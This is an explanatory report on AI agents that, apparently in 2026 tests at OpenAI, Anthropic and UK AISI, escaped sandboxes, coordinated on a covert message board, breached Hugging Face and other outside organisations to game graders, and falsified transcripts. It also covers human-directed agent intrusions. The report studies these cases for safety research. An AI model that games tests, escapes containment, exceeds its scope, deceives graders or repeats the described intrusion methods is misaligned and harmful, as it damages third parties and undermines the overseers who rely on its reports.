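Several agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about their test. On 10 July, one of them found Hugging Face users' login credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. OpenAI counts 14 valid credentials, while Wijk and colleagues mention two. Early the next morning, the same agent used a flaw in Hugging Face's systems to obtain confidential data, including credentials for the live systems that serve the company's users.

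One agent's discovery spread through the board and led to a mass attack on Hugging Face. About a fifth of the agents on the board were taking part before agents confirmed this first breach. The share then rose above 90%, and about 700 agents joined in all. A few refused, and *Deviant Machines* (2026), an academic study of such incidents, quotes one that called the activity "clearly unethical" and wrote "We won't".

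On the afternoon of 11 July, an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face production machine for the first time. Agents went on to run code on 41 such machines and took full control of at least one. They also gained administrator-level access to a connected cluster (a group of machines managed together) and downloaded four private code repositories. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code in one place to having high-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

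Hugging Face's investigation reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July, according to the company's summary, which is reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Most of these attempts failed, but the intruder needed only a few to work, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage*. The true number of actions must be higher, because Hugging Face could count only those it recovered, largely from logs on the outside system that the agents had used as a base. The company also wrote of "the agent" in the singular because it could not see that hundreds were involved.

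The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or CyberGym, a similar test. The agents also took many of Hugging Face's internal credentials and changed a private code repository, but the change never reached a released product.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, most of the agents in the attack, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at once for a reason unrelated to Hugging Face's defences. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended the runs, but could not identify it. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were responsible.

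### What were they looking for?

OpenAI and Hugging Face both describe the break-in as an attempt to steal test solutions, but Wijk and colleagues think most agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could get passing scores on tasks they had judged impossible.

To check this, Wijk and colleagues had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. When it had to pick a main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues had no time to inspect these classifications closely, and they consider the two motives hard to separate. The disagreement is therefore fairly small, and on either account the agents broke into a company to pass a test.

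The agents may not have needed to build anything. Within hours of the first message, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the expected answer for any task. They didn't submit these answers because they assumed the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI had set up no such check, so according to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have got perfect scores by submitting the answers.

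### How much the independent review could see

The figures of 1,200 agents on the board and 700 in the attack come from Wijk and colleagues, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could investigate, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all their material dates from 7 July or later. They saw one transcript from before the server was rebuilt. Their remit excluded the events of May and the later damage to OpenAI's own systems. They relied on the two companies for technical details of what happened inside Hugging Face.

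For that period, they had the contents of the main board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They estimate that these captured a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The material was far too long for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors but not lying, though they say they might not have noticed if it had lied. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts while trying to mislead the automated graders.

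OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published review. The reviewers say this removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. The large counts are probably about right, since they are based on messages the reviewers could trace to individual agents. The descriptions of motive and teamwork deserve more caution because they depend more on a model's interpretation of other models.

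### Which steps were living off the land?

The agents repurposed tools, used credentials they found, and exploited flaws. The table sorts the main steps.

| Date (2026) | What agents did | How they did it |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Turned the package server into a message board | Repurposing |
| 13 May | Searched Hugging Face as one of its users | Found credential |
| 26 May | Reached the internet from closed sandboxes | Flaw |
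| 26 May | Set up a web relay, starting from approved web access | Found credentials and repurposing |
| 26 June–4 July | Took over the package server and added plugins | New flaw, then repurposing |
| 8 July | Built a second board on the new server | Repurposing |
| 8–9 July | Reached the internet again | New flaws |
| 9 July | Took over an application hosted on Modal | Hard to classify |
| 9–13 July | Stored files in a stranger's account at another company | Found credential |
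| 10 July | Gained the use of Hugging Face accounts | Found credentials |
| 11 July | Entered Hugging Face's production systems | New flaws, with found credentials |
| 11–13 July | Spread through Hugging Face's network | Mostly credentials taken during the break-in |

The message board is the clearest example of a capability that agents assembled from what was already there. It relied on a server that stored files as intended and a login that worked as OpenAI had set it up, so there was no flaw to patch. OpenAI blocked the flaw that had made agents administrators in June, and agents who tried to regain those powers on 9 July failed. But agents had the board running again within a day of the new runs starting, using a different ordinary function.

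Found credentials fit the idea of living off the land less neatly. Human intruders who work this way also use valid logins, but the Hugging Face logins were on the public internet, not in the agents' sandboxes, and agents in closed sandboxes had to get out before they could collect them. Once an agent had posted the logins to the board, they were part of every other participant's surroundings.

In the July break-in, agents needed new flaws to leave the closed sandboxes and again to get from an ordinary user's account into Hugging Face's production machines. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), a study of incidents at three AI companies, also describes that entry as combining exposed credentials and vulnerabilities. The software developer Willison (2026) noted that JFrog's release notes for a new version of Artifactory credited OpenAI with finding eight vulnerabilities.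 This gives a rough measure of how much flaw-finding was going on, though not all of them necessarily played a part in reaching Hugging Face.

How much an agent has to exploit depends on how closed its sandbox is. The agents that had approved web access in May built a relay without needing a new flaw in the package server. They also used strangers' accounts on an outside company's service without authorisation, but they did not get into Hugging Face's production systems.

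The takeover on Modal is hard to classify. OpenAI says its agent exploited the application, while Hugging Face says the agent "abused" it and describes it as a public tool for evaluating code. The application required no login. If a service will run code for any visitor, it is hard to say where unwelcome use ends and a break-in begins, although gaining full control of the customer's environment was surely more than the application's owner intended.

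Inside Hugging Face, the agents worked more like Volt Typhoon, using the company's own access systems, including its private network, to get further in. They kept less strictly to existing tools, though, because they also ran a small control program of their own on the machines they had taken over. They sent it instructions through a public dataset on Hugging Face, repurposing a service in a way ATT&CK already describes.

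This is a case of undirected use, although OpenAI had told the July agents to attack software, limited to the target that each task named. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a later study that put a group of agents to work on research, quotes OpenAI's description of their other actions as "dangerous actions that no human directed". Many agents did take directions from other agents. The May agents had ordinary work, such as filling in a spreadsheet, so the first board is better evidence that agents can drift into this behaviour without being told to hack.

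The board also meant that an agent that could not have found a new flaw might still use one that another agent had written up. A GPT-5.6 Sol agent reproduced the research model's method of running commands on a Hugging Face machine, although the company's systems then rejected its attempts to go further. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) reports that a different model, GLM 5.2, hacked systems outside its task at very high rates when it was given an impossible task and a simulated board with working exploits already on it.

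On 19 July, agents that had played no part in the original attack, running on a different OpenAI model, found keys and code from the earlier activity in a part of the package server that anyone on the system could read. They used them to become administrators again, without needing a new flaw to steal the key as the earlier agents had.

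## When does an agent turn to tools it was not meant to use?

Agents mostly turn to tools they were not meant to use when a task looks impossible and they have plenty of time to keep trying. This was true of the OpenAI message board incident and several others that came to light in 2026. But different models behave very differently in the same situation, so a hard task can't be the whole explanation. People disagree about how much of the rest to blame on the model, and Anthropic changed its own answer within six weeks.

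### How training can reward it

Reward hacking means earning the score for a task without doing the task as its designer meant. Developers train agents largely by trial and error. An agent attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and a high score makes the agent more likely to act the same way again. The grader often checks only the result, so an agent that reaches it with a tool it was not supposed to use earns the same reward as one that did the task as intended, and becomes a little more likely to use such a tool again.

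In an example OpenAI gives from training, an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time on a practice social media site, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent searched its surroundings and found that its browser had full administrator rights. It used them to take control of the machine and change the time, and it got the reward. This is a nearly pure case of repurposing, and it relied on the kind of misconfiguration that GTFOBins documents.

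Another agent had to rebuild a software library without seeing the original. It used a flaw in the set-up to reach the original and copied it. This was an exploit rather than a case of repurposing a tool, but training rewarded it too.

OpenAI later searched the written reasoning from its training runs for similar behaviour. What it calls "out-of-bounds infrastructure probing" rose during one run that contributed to the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The overall rate of improvised messages between agents stayed roughly the same, but more serious cases, such as sharing data that agents weren't meant to share, rose sharply. The probing data cover only part of one run, so they are evidence of an upward trend there but weak evidence about other models.

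A developer can't simply punish every shortcut, because finding one is often what a customer wants. Most of the cheating OpenAI saw consisted of finding answers on public websites or in old versions of code.

An experiment in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) provides better evidence that training can cause the behaviour. The company deliberately trained a large model on 80 training environments that it knew were open to cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems far more than it had before the extra training. Anthropic later reported that the model carried out the attack in 38% of runs in a simplified copy of the Hugging Face incident, while eight of the company's production models never did.

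Rewarded cheating was more concentrated in those 80 environments than in Anthropic's real training. When Anthropic froze changes to the real environments in April 2026 and checked them, it flagged just over 10% for problems of all kinds, including tasks that were merely broken. The experiment therefore shows that rewarded cheating can produce this behaviour, but not that it did so in any particular released model.

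### When OpenAI's agents strayed

ExploitGym, the test that the July agents were taking, has 898 tasks. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of them, or 22%. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a solved one.

ExploitGym's creators think some of its unsolved tasks are impossible, though others may just be very hard. The difference probably has little effect on what an agent does once it has run out of approaches. OpenAI says its models rarely gave up on any ExploitGym task and turned to more out-of-bounds methods as they went on.

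Agents also joined the board more often when OpenAI let them reason for longer, and some had far larger reasoning budgets than its customers can buy. Hard tasks also keep agents working longer, so difficulty and time tend to increase together. But OpenAI set the budgets, and if it spread them evenly across easy and hard tasks, the extra time must have had some effect apart from difficulty.

The largest effect OpenAI reports comes from the model's instructions and its harness, the software around it. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and instructions OpenAI uses in its products, instead of the sparse instructions it gives research models. The product instructions encourage an agent to stay within bounds.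 Because the harness and instructions changed together, it isn't clear which lowered the rate more.

OpenAI writes that the rate at which agents stray "can" fall a hundredfold, but it gives no starting rate. If half of all agents strayed at first, one in 200 would still stray after the drop. That would be a very good result for a single customer, but at that rate at least a hundred of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched in July would have strayed.

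### Four break-ins from Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that, across 141,006 test runs, the company's models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In August, the company found a fourth incident, from January, among runs with internet access that the search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged for signs of internet access. In September, Anthropic reported that the wider search had found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

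All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine and retrieve hidden data. An outside firm, Irregular, built all of the exercises. Each prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a configuration error. None of the prompts put any system off limits. The four incidents involved seven runs, each lasting between 10 and 34 hours.

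| Model | What went wrong with the task | What it used against outsiders | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | It cut off its own target by accident and could not quit | A password left in a file, then more credentials | Its budget ran out |
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | It made no headway, then found a real company with nearly the same name as its target | Weaknesses in the company's web application | In the run studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
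| Claude Mythos 5 | Its plan depended on a public service outside the exercise | Found credentials, a throwaway email account and malware it wrote itself | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down after 24 hours | Exposed credentials and a well-known type of flaw | It recognised a real company and stopped |

The Opus 4.6 case comes closest to living off the land, because the model got administrator access with a password someone had left exposed. Opus 4.7 did ordinary hacking when it attacked a web application from outside, downloaded users' data and deleted an account.

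Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to invited partners, used both tools it found and one it made. It reached the internet with credentials it found inside the exercise, and it used a public software registry that accepts uploads from strangers. But it made the malicious package it uploaded there, which is not living off the land. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, probably all of them security companies' scanners. One scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that security company's live database.

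Anthropic said in its July account that its models had used only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Unlike OpenAI's agents, they could already reach the internet, so they did not need to exploit a new flaw to get out.

### A UK test with the internet left on

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests new models, had an incident of its own in late July. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models attacked simulated networks. UK AISI had left internet access on so that agents could download tools, and it hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5's actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment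 of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. The project is hosted on GitHub, and the accounts and comments all worked as designed. The agent mainly abused the trust of the people using the site, so the case is closer to fraud than to repurposing or exploitation.

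In another case, much more like OpenAI's message board, an agent left public notes on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found the notes and reused the accounts it had left behind.

To find out why Mythos 5 had attacked the maintainer, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at UK AISI replayed the incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Agents on long tasks periodically summarise their earlier work and continue from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted its malicious code, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Software simulated the results of its actions, so nothing reached the real internet. Separately, the researchers asked the model directly about the attack.

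With about four edits, Mythos 5's output described the attack as harmful and outside its task in more than half of the samples. The model still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Every model in this comparison except Claude Opus 5.5 often attacked in situations where, when asked, it said an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between the models' answers and their actions was clear in just three of the seven.

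### Was the test environment to blame?

In July, Anthropic judged its first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It had told its models they were in a simulation without internet access, so when the models encountered real systems, they "arguably reasonably" assumed these were part of the exercise. On this view, the remedy is better sandboxes.

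By 31 August, Anthropic still thought the set-up had contributed, but it also blamed the models for motivated reasoning (interpreting the evidence to reach a convenient conclusion) and for being willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. On 9 September, it withdrew part of the July account, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

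The company's own experiments had undercut the idea of an honest mistake, at least for Mythos 5. The company showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the incident in isolation, and they classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified the systems as real in about 1% of its actions.

Anthropic also replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, with stronger signs that the systems were real. The share of replays in which the model's output described the systems as real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went on to act outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. This suggests that a false belief that the systems were not real wasn't driving the behaviour.

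The research model probably stopped by chance in the original run, so its stopping without being told to is less encouraging than it seemed. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

But the environment did matter. When Anthropic gave the research model a permitted way to abandon a broken task, the model used it in every replay, within four turns of losing its target. The early Opus 4.6 tried to quit, found that a fault in the harness prevented it, and tried seven more times during the run. Both cases suggest that some of these break-ins happened because the agent had no working way to stop.

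UK AISI also found that in a number of its runs, its own misconfigured prompt led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that no solution existed within the permitted scope. In other runs, the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly and still targeted outsiders.

Public discussion of the UK incident also shifted from how to test agents safely to what was wrong with the model. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic first responded by calling for a broader conversation about how to test capable agents safely. By October, Anthropic and UK AISI were publishing separate studies of the model's faults. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) treats faults in the model and faults in the test environment as separate problems, arguing that a test environment has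 to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves.

### Was the agent doing what it was asked?

The agents at Anthropic and UK AISI had instructions to hack something, and none of Anthropic's prompts specified where to stop. A misunderstanding of its orders explains much of Opus 4.7's behavior. When Anthropic questioned it at points during the attack, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had permission.

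In unmodified replays of the incident, Opus 4.7 acted against the company 69% of the time, and adding a record showing that the business was years old barely changed that. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the figure to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read data without changing anything. A note from the operator cut it to zero. A sentence about scope in the original prompt would quite possibly have prevented the incident.

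Instructions were less effective at restraining Mythos 5. A reminder of what was in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% of the time when the model had worked for three turns since reading it. Anthropic suspects that an agent continues a course of action because it has already begun it.

Momentum may also explain an apparent conflict between the two sets of replays. Anthropic found that one plain statement that a system was on the public internet always stopped Mythos 5 from following its original plan, though in 22% of cases the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Järviniemi and colleagues added 16 pieces of evidence without any effect on the attack. Anthropic's statement was in the latest result, before the model had committed to its plan, while the UK team's edits were spread through a long summary of an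 attack already under way.

Agents sometimes turn to tools they were not meant to use even when nobody has told them to hack. OpenAI's timestamp agent was only posting to a website. Anthropic also built simulated tasks in software engineering, data work and system maintenance that an agent could finish only by probing or breaking its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs. Sonnet 4.6, an older model, had the highest rate at 70%, though Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst in its commentary.

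The table compares the four Claude models that took this test, Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise and a larger UK simulation. Each of the UK simulation's 100 scenarios began with a summary of failed attempts at the permitted target.

| Model | UK simulation: tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Anthropic's hacking simulation: took a severely harmful action | Anthropic's sandbox simulation: tried to get out |
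|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% | 0% |

The models in each column faced the same kind of impossible or frustrating task, yet their rates differ enormously, so neither a faulty environment nor the instructions can explain the difference. Results for the same model also vary between columns. Opus 5 looks almost harmless in the UK simulation but fairly alarming in Anthropic's hacking exercise, partly because Anthropic counted more kinds of action, such as faking an identity, and its automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour. The order of the models is more reliable than any single percentage.

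Training is a plausible explanation for the difference. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which had practised on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where it could earn the reward only by accepting failure. The company released the other version, which employees found more usable, but now calls removing those tasks a mistake.

In a later experiment, Anthropic took a half-trained copy of the model and gave it a wider set of such tasks. Its average score for biased reasoning fell from 5.2 to 2.8, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. The version of Mythos 5 released to customers scored 4.1.

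Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's habit of explaining evidence away. Mild forms of biased reasoning appeared in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes for the models it checked, and did not become more common during training. OpenAI, by contrast, found that probing increased over training. The two companies measured different things, but training's role is less clear for Mythos 5's habit than for the general habit of turning to other tools when one is blocked.

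The evidence best fits the view that an agent turns to tools it was not meant to use when its task is broken or impossible and nothing blocks it from using them. How often a given model does this seems to depend largely on its training. Unclear instructions make it more likely, especially for some models.

### What tests without safeguards can tell

All these tests ran without some of the protections that come with commercial models. The missing protections serve different purposes, which affects what the results mean for ordinary users.

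Both UK AISI and Anthropic switched off classifiers, programs that watch a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous ones. A classifier doesn't change what the model is inclined to do, so testing without one is a fair way to see what the model would attempt. But OpenAI's hundredfold drop suggests that product instructions do change what the model attempts. Tests without those instructions will therefore overstate how often an agent strays in a finished product.

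Tests can also make a model look safer than it is. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5 considered the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of samples, while Anthropic's newer models did so much more often and attacked much less. The researchers could not tell whether the newer models had become better behaved or better at recognising when they were being tested.

GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code in the UK simulation, but it mostly cited practical obstacles when it held back. A more capable model with the same inclinations might have gone through with it, which may partly explain the higher rates in later OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Sol delivered malicious code in 7% of samples and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had reported this increase before the wider comparison came out. The 32% is hard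 to interpret because GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

The real incidents don't establish a rate either. They occurred in seven of 481 million runs, but fewer than 2% of the transcripts from those 481 million runs showed any sign of internet access, and nobody knows how many of the rest gave the model an impossible task.

Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its four incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out an attack. UK AISI says the set-ups it tested are not on sale. These reassurances seem right for most customers, at least about break-ins at outside companies, but they are weaker for partners who use Mythos 5 itself. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that these partners get the model without the classifiers built into the related public model, Fable 5,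 and use it for defensive security work, which is much closer to the test conditions than everyday tasks such as drafting emails.

Tests of milder straying resemble ordinary office work even more closely. Links break, servers go down and passwords expire at work, and an agent running overnight has hours to look for another way. A company that builds its own harness, as the retailer with the sales chart might, also has to write its own instructions about staying within bounds. If the retailer's agent can't reach the sales table, whether it reports the failure or looks for another credential will depend on which model the retailer chose and whether anyone told the agent it could stop.

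## When people direct agents to break in, what do the agents use?

In the cases published so far, agents directed to break in have usually exploited known flaws, using public security tools or code they wrote themselves, and then moved through the victim's systems with credentials they found. They have also repurposed the victim's own software, though most rely on it less than Volt Typhoon does.

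Nearly all the evidence comes from companies that sell security services or AI models. Their descriptions of the tools are probably more dependable than their descriptions of how much the agent did alone, because tools leave files and logs, while the companies often have to guess how much a person did.

### An espionage campaign run through Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gave the first detailed account of agents doing most of the work in a real campaign. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group, which it calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. The group had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

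Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work by itself. People chose the targets, then approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen credentials, and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, exploiting it and exploring the system behind it, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. The operators had told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences, and their software split the operation into tasks that looked routine on their own.

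The campaign relied "overwhelmingly" on open-source security tools, such as network scanners and password crackers. The group ran these on its own dedicated machines instead of using the victims' tools, so this part of the campaign was not living off the land, even though it involved little custom malware.

Claude came closer to this inside the victims' networks, where it collected passwords and certificates, worked out which systems each one opened, and logged in to databases and other internal services. In one case, it also created a new account so it could get back in later. The custom code was mainly the software the group had built to coordinate its agents and the exploits Claude wrote for particular flaws.

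Anthropic reports that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained logins that did not work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic could see only the group's use of Claude, so its account is weaker on anything the group did by other means.

### A failed campaign and a ten-hour breach

In July 2026, an agent accidentally exposed an attacker's methods to researchers at Unit 42. It started a file server in its own home directory, which let the researchers read its configuration and chat logs, according to IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign*. The attacker, a Chinese speaker, was running the model DeepSeek in an open-source harness called Hermes Agent.

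This agent could list targets, look up known flaws, find tools to exploit them and start an attack without a person's help. When its first attempts failed, it researched more valuable flaws and tried those. The agent and its operator, who also attacked manually, went after more than 460 targets in total. Unit 42 could confirm only three successes, which yielded only basic data.

We can't learn much about living off the land from this case, because the agent hardly got inside anything. An agent can't use a shell or a stored password on a company's server if it can't reach the server. Andy Piazza of Unit 42 told IT Brew that most of the AI attacks his team was seeing were "not very successful".

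Two months later, the company published Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, which describes a case that went very differently. A ransomware attacker used several agents, running on frontier models, to breach another company's network in under ten hours. The investigators think the same work would normally take human operators about two weeks. They counted more than 50 ATT&CK techniques but found that the attacker needed no previously unknown flaw.

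After the attacker got in through a service exposed to the internet, the agents relied at nearly every step on something the company already owned. They searched the company's code for passwords and tokens that developers had left there, then used these to get into the system where the company kept its secrets. There they took administrators' credentials. They then misused the company's automated build system to get keys to its cloud accounts.

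That makes it the clearest published case of directed agents living off the land, though the attacker also used custom scripts to manage the operation. Unit 42 is highly confident that AI wrote those scripts. The agents also tried to plant backdoors in the files that define the company's cloud systems, but failed because the company had protected those files against unreviewed changes.

A person still set the objectives and made the consequential decisions. Some of the evidence for the agents' role comes from the attacker, who described the set-up during ransom negotiations and had an obvious reason to sound formidable. Unit 42 also found traces that fit the description, including parallel calls to several models. The company uses the article to promote a service against AI-driven attacks, so the comparison with two weeks of human work calls for some caution.

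More cases followed in November. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes campaigns that Unit 42 tracked, in which attackers used autonomous agents and standard tools to automate intrusions across several platforms. Its listed subjects include credential theft, movement between machines, and a remote access trojan, which is malware that gives an intruder control of a computer. The attackers therefore probably did not rely on standard tools alone.

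### Attackers take up the testers' agents

Intruders have begun to use AI agents made for security testers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), written with Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, describes recent intrusions in which attackers used ARTEX and similar penetration-testing frameworks to automate much of the work. A month earlier, Google had described the more advanced attackers as just beginning to move from simple prompts to agents.

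*China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies* (Bosch, 2026) reports that US officials believe intruders used ARTEX in recent breaches involving systems at the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture. If the officials are right, such frameworks already work against organisations that take security seriously. But their belief is weaker evidence than a published forensic analysis would be.

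Google Threat Intelligence Group's earlier *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a suspected Chinese group using two such frameworks, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Hexstrike switched between public reconnaissance tools on its own and worked with a memory system that stored its findings about the target. Strix used several agents to find and confirm flaws.

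These agents chose among tools that somebody had already selected and connected for them, so their choices are weaker evidence of what a model would use if it had only a shell and the victim's own software. The same is true of GTG-1002, whose operators had prepared a full set of security tools before Claude began.

Agents can also put together a campaign with much less preparation. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports another case from Google's research, in which attackers used agents to take over a cloud resource and then plan, build and run a mass credential-theft campaign, all in less than six hours.

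### JadePuffer

In July 2026, the cloud-security company Sysdig reported what it considers the first documented ransomware operation that a language model ran from end to end. Clark (2026) names the operator in the title, *JADEPUFFER*, and describes an attack that combined old flaws, credentials found along the way, a database's own functions and code written on the spot.

The agent entered through a known flaw in a server running Langflow, a program for building AI applications. It gathered keys and passwords there, then opened a storage system that still had its default password. Its real target was a different server running a production database. The agent logged in to the database with an administrator's password, but Sysdig does not know where the password came from. It also attacked a connected service that had a flaw from 2021 and a default signing key that has been public since 2020.

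The agent then used the database's own encryption function to lock 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom demand in a new table. It did not need a separate ransomware program. The agent never saved the encryption key, so the victim could not have recovered the records by paying.

The agent wrote code around these borrowed functions, and Sysdig captured more than 600 distinct pieces of it, many with comments explaining what each step was for. When one login failed, the agent took 31 seconds to produce a working fix for the specific cause. Clark argues that a person could not have diagnosed the fault and rewritten the code so fast, which is convincing evidence that a model was making the moment-to-moment decisions.

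It is weaker evidence that no person was involved, because Sysdig could not see the agent's instructions. Aaron Walton of the security company Expel thinks a human operator still directed the model and that the operator looked unskilled, partly because nobody had stored the key. *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) presents Walton's view as a correction to the headlines. His view conflicts less with Clark's argument that a person with little skill can now run such an operation by setting an agent to work.

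Clark also reports that the model read and acted on text planted on its target, so the Langflow server may have been at least partly a decoy. If it was, the agent's choices there depended partly on what Sysdig had left for it to find. The encrypted records were on the other server, and Sysdig says they belonged to a real victim.

Later that month, the operator entered the same Langflow server again and brought its own compiled program, ENCFORGE, which targets about 180 types of file used in machine learning (Infosecurity Magazine, *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models*). *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) describes the program as ransomware built to destroy AI models.

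The threat-intelligence company ZeroFox finds the techniques unremarkable and attaches more importance to the three weeks it took to produce new tooling. Three weeks is also roughly the gap between Sysdig's two publications, so the work may have taken more or less time. The same operator used a built-in function in one attack and custom software in another, most likely because the targets differed. A database's encryption function suits records in the database, but AI models are usually stored in ordinary files outside it.

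### An intruder that brought its own malware

Cisco's research group, Talos, has followed an intruder it calls UAT-10147, which brings far more of its own software. *UAT-10147 deploys SPECTRE* (Chen, 2026) describes a custom program, SPECTRE, that lets the intruder control different kinds of computer, steal credentials and get past security software. According to the security company ReversingLabs, Talos found signs that AI helped write both SPECTRE and an accompanying rootkit, a program that hides deep in an operating system.

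According to PolySwarm's *UAT-10147 Uses AI-Assisted Workflows to Deploy SPECTRE Backdoor* (2026), UAT-10147 is a Chinese-speaking threat actor that is after money and combines its custom malware with known flaws, open-source tools and other people's backdoors. Its targets include governments, universities and media companies in Brazil, Canada, Vietnam and elsewhere. AI supplied operating plans, scripts, troubleshooting and checks on whether an attack had worked. The website CyberExperts says this suggests "semi-autonomous" operation, which seems a fair term for work that falls between occasional coding help and an agent that runs the whole attack.

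In December, Talos published a reconstruction of the group's attack on a Vietnamese government server. Chen (2026), in *Countering AI with AI*, traces scouting, attacks on credentials, and attempts to exploit web applications and mapping software. The material came from a server the group had left exposed. ThreatRoundup's *UAT-10147’s Exposed Server Shows AI Scales Attacks, Not Success* (2026) reports that the server held 6,360 files, with logs of scans of more than 650,000 systems. More than 200 of the files, or about 3%, show strong signs of AI help.

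The successful break-ins used old flaws that already had patches. The group managed to run commands on 24 of 13,028 machines that used one kind of web-hosting software, or about one in 540. AI had evidently helped the group try to break into many machines, but most attempts failed.

UAT-10147 shows that an intruder who uses AI inside a victim's system does not have to rely on the tools already there. A reusable implant is useful to a group that attacks so many servers because it works in much the same way on each one, whereas the tools and passwords on the servers vary.

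### A test on a hardened network

Real cases don't show how much an agent could have done without its operator. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test in which no person helped. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with stronger security than the institute's earlier one, and its designers did not plant a way in. The two OpenAI models named in the title compromised it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack on Hugging Face, never compromised it.

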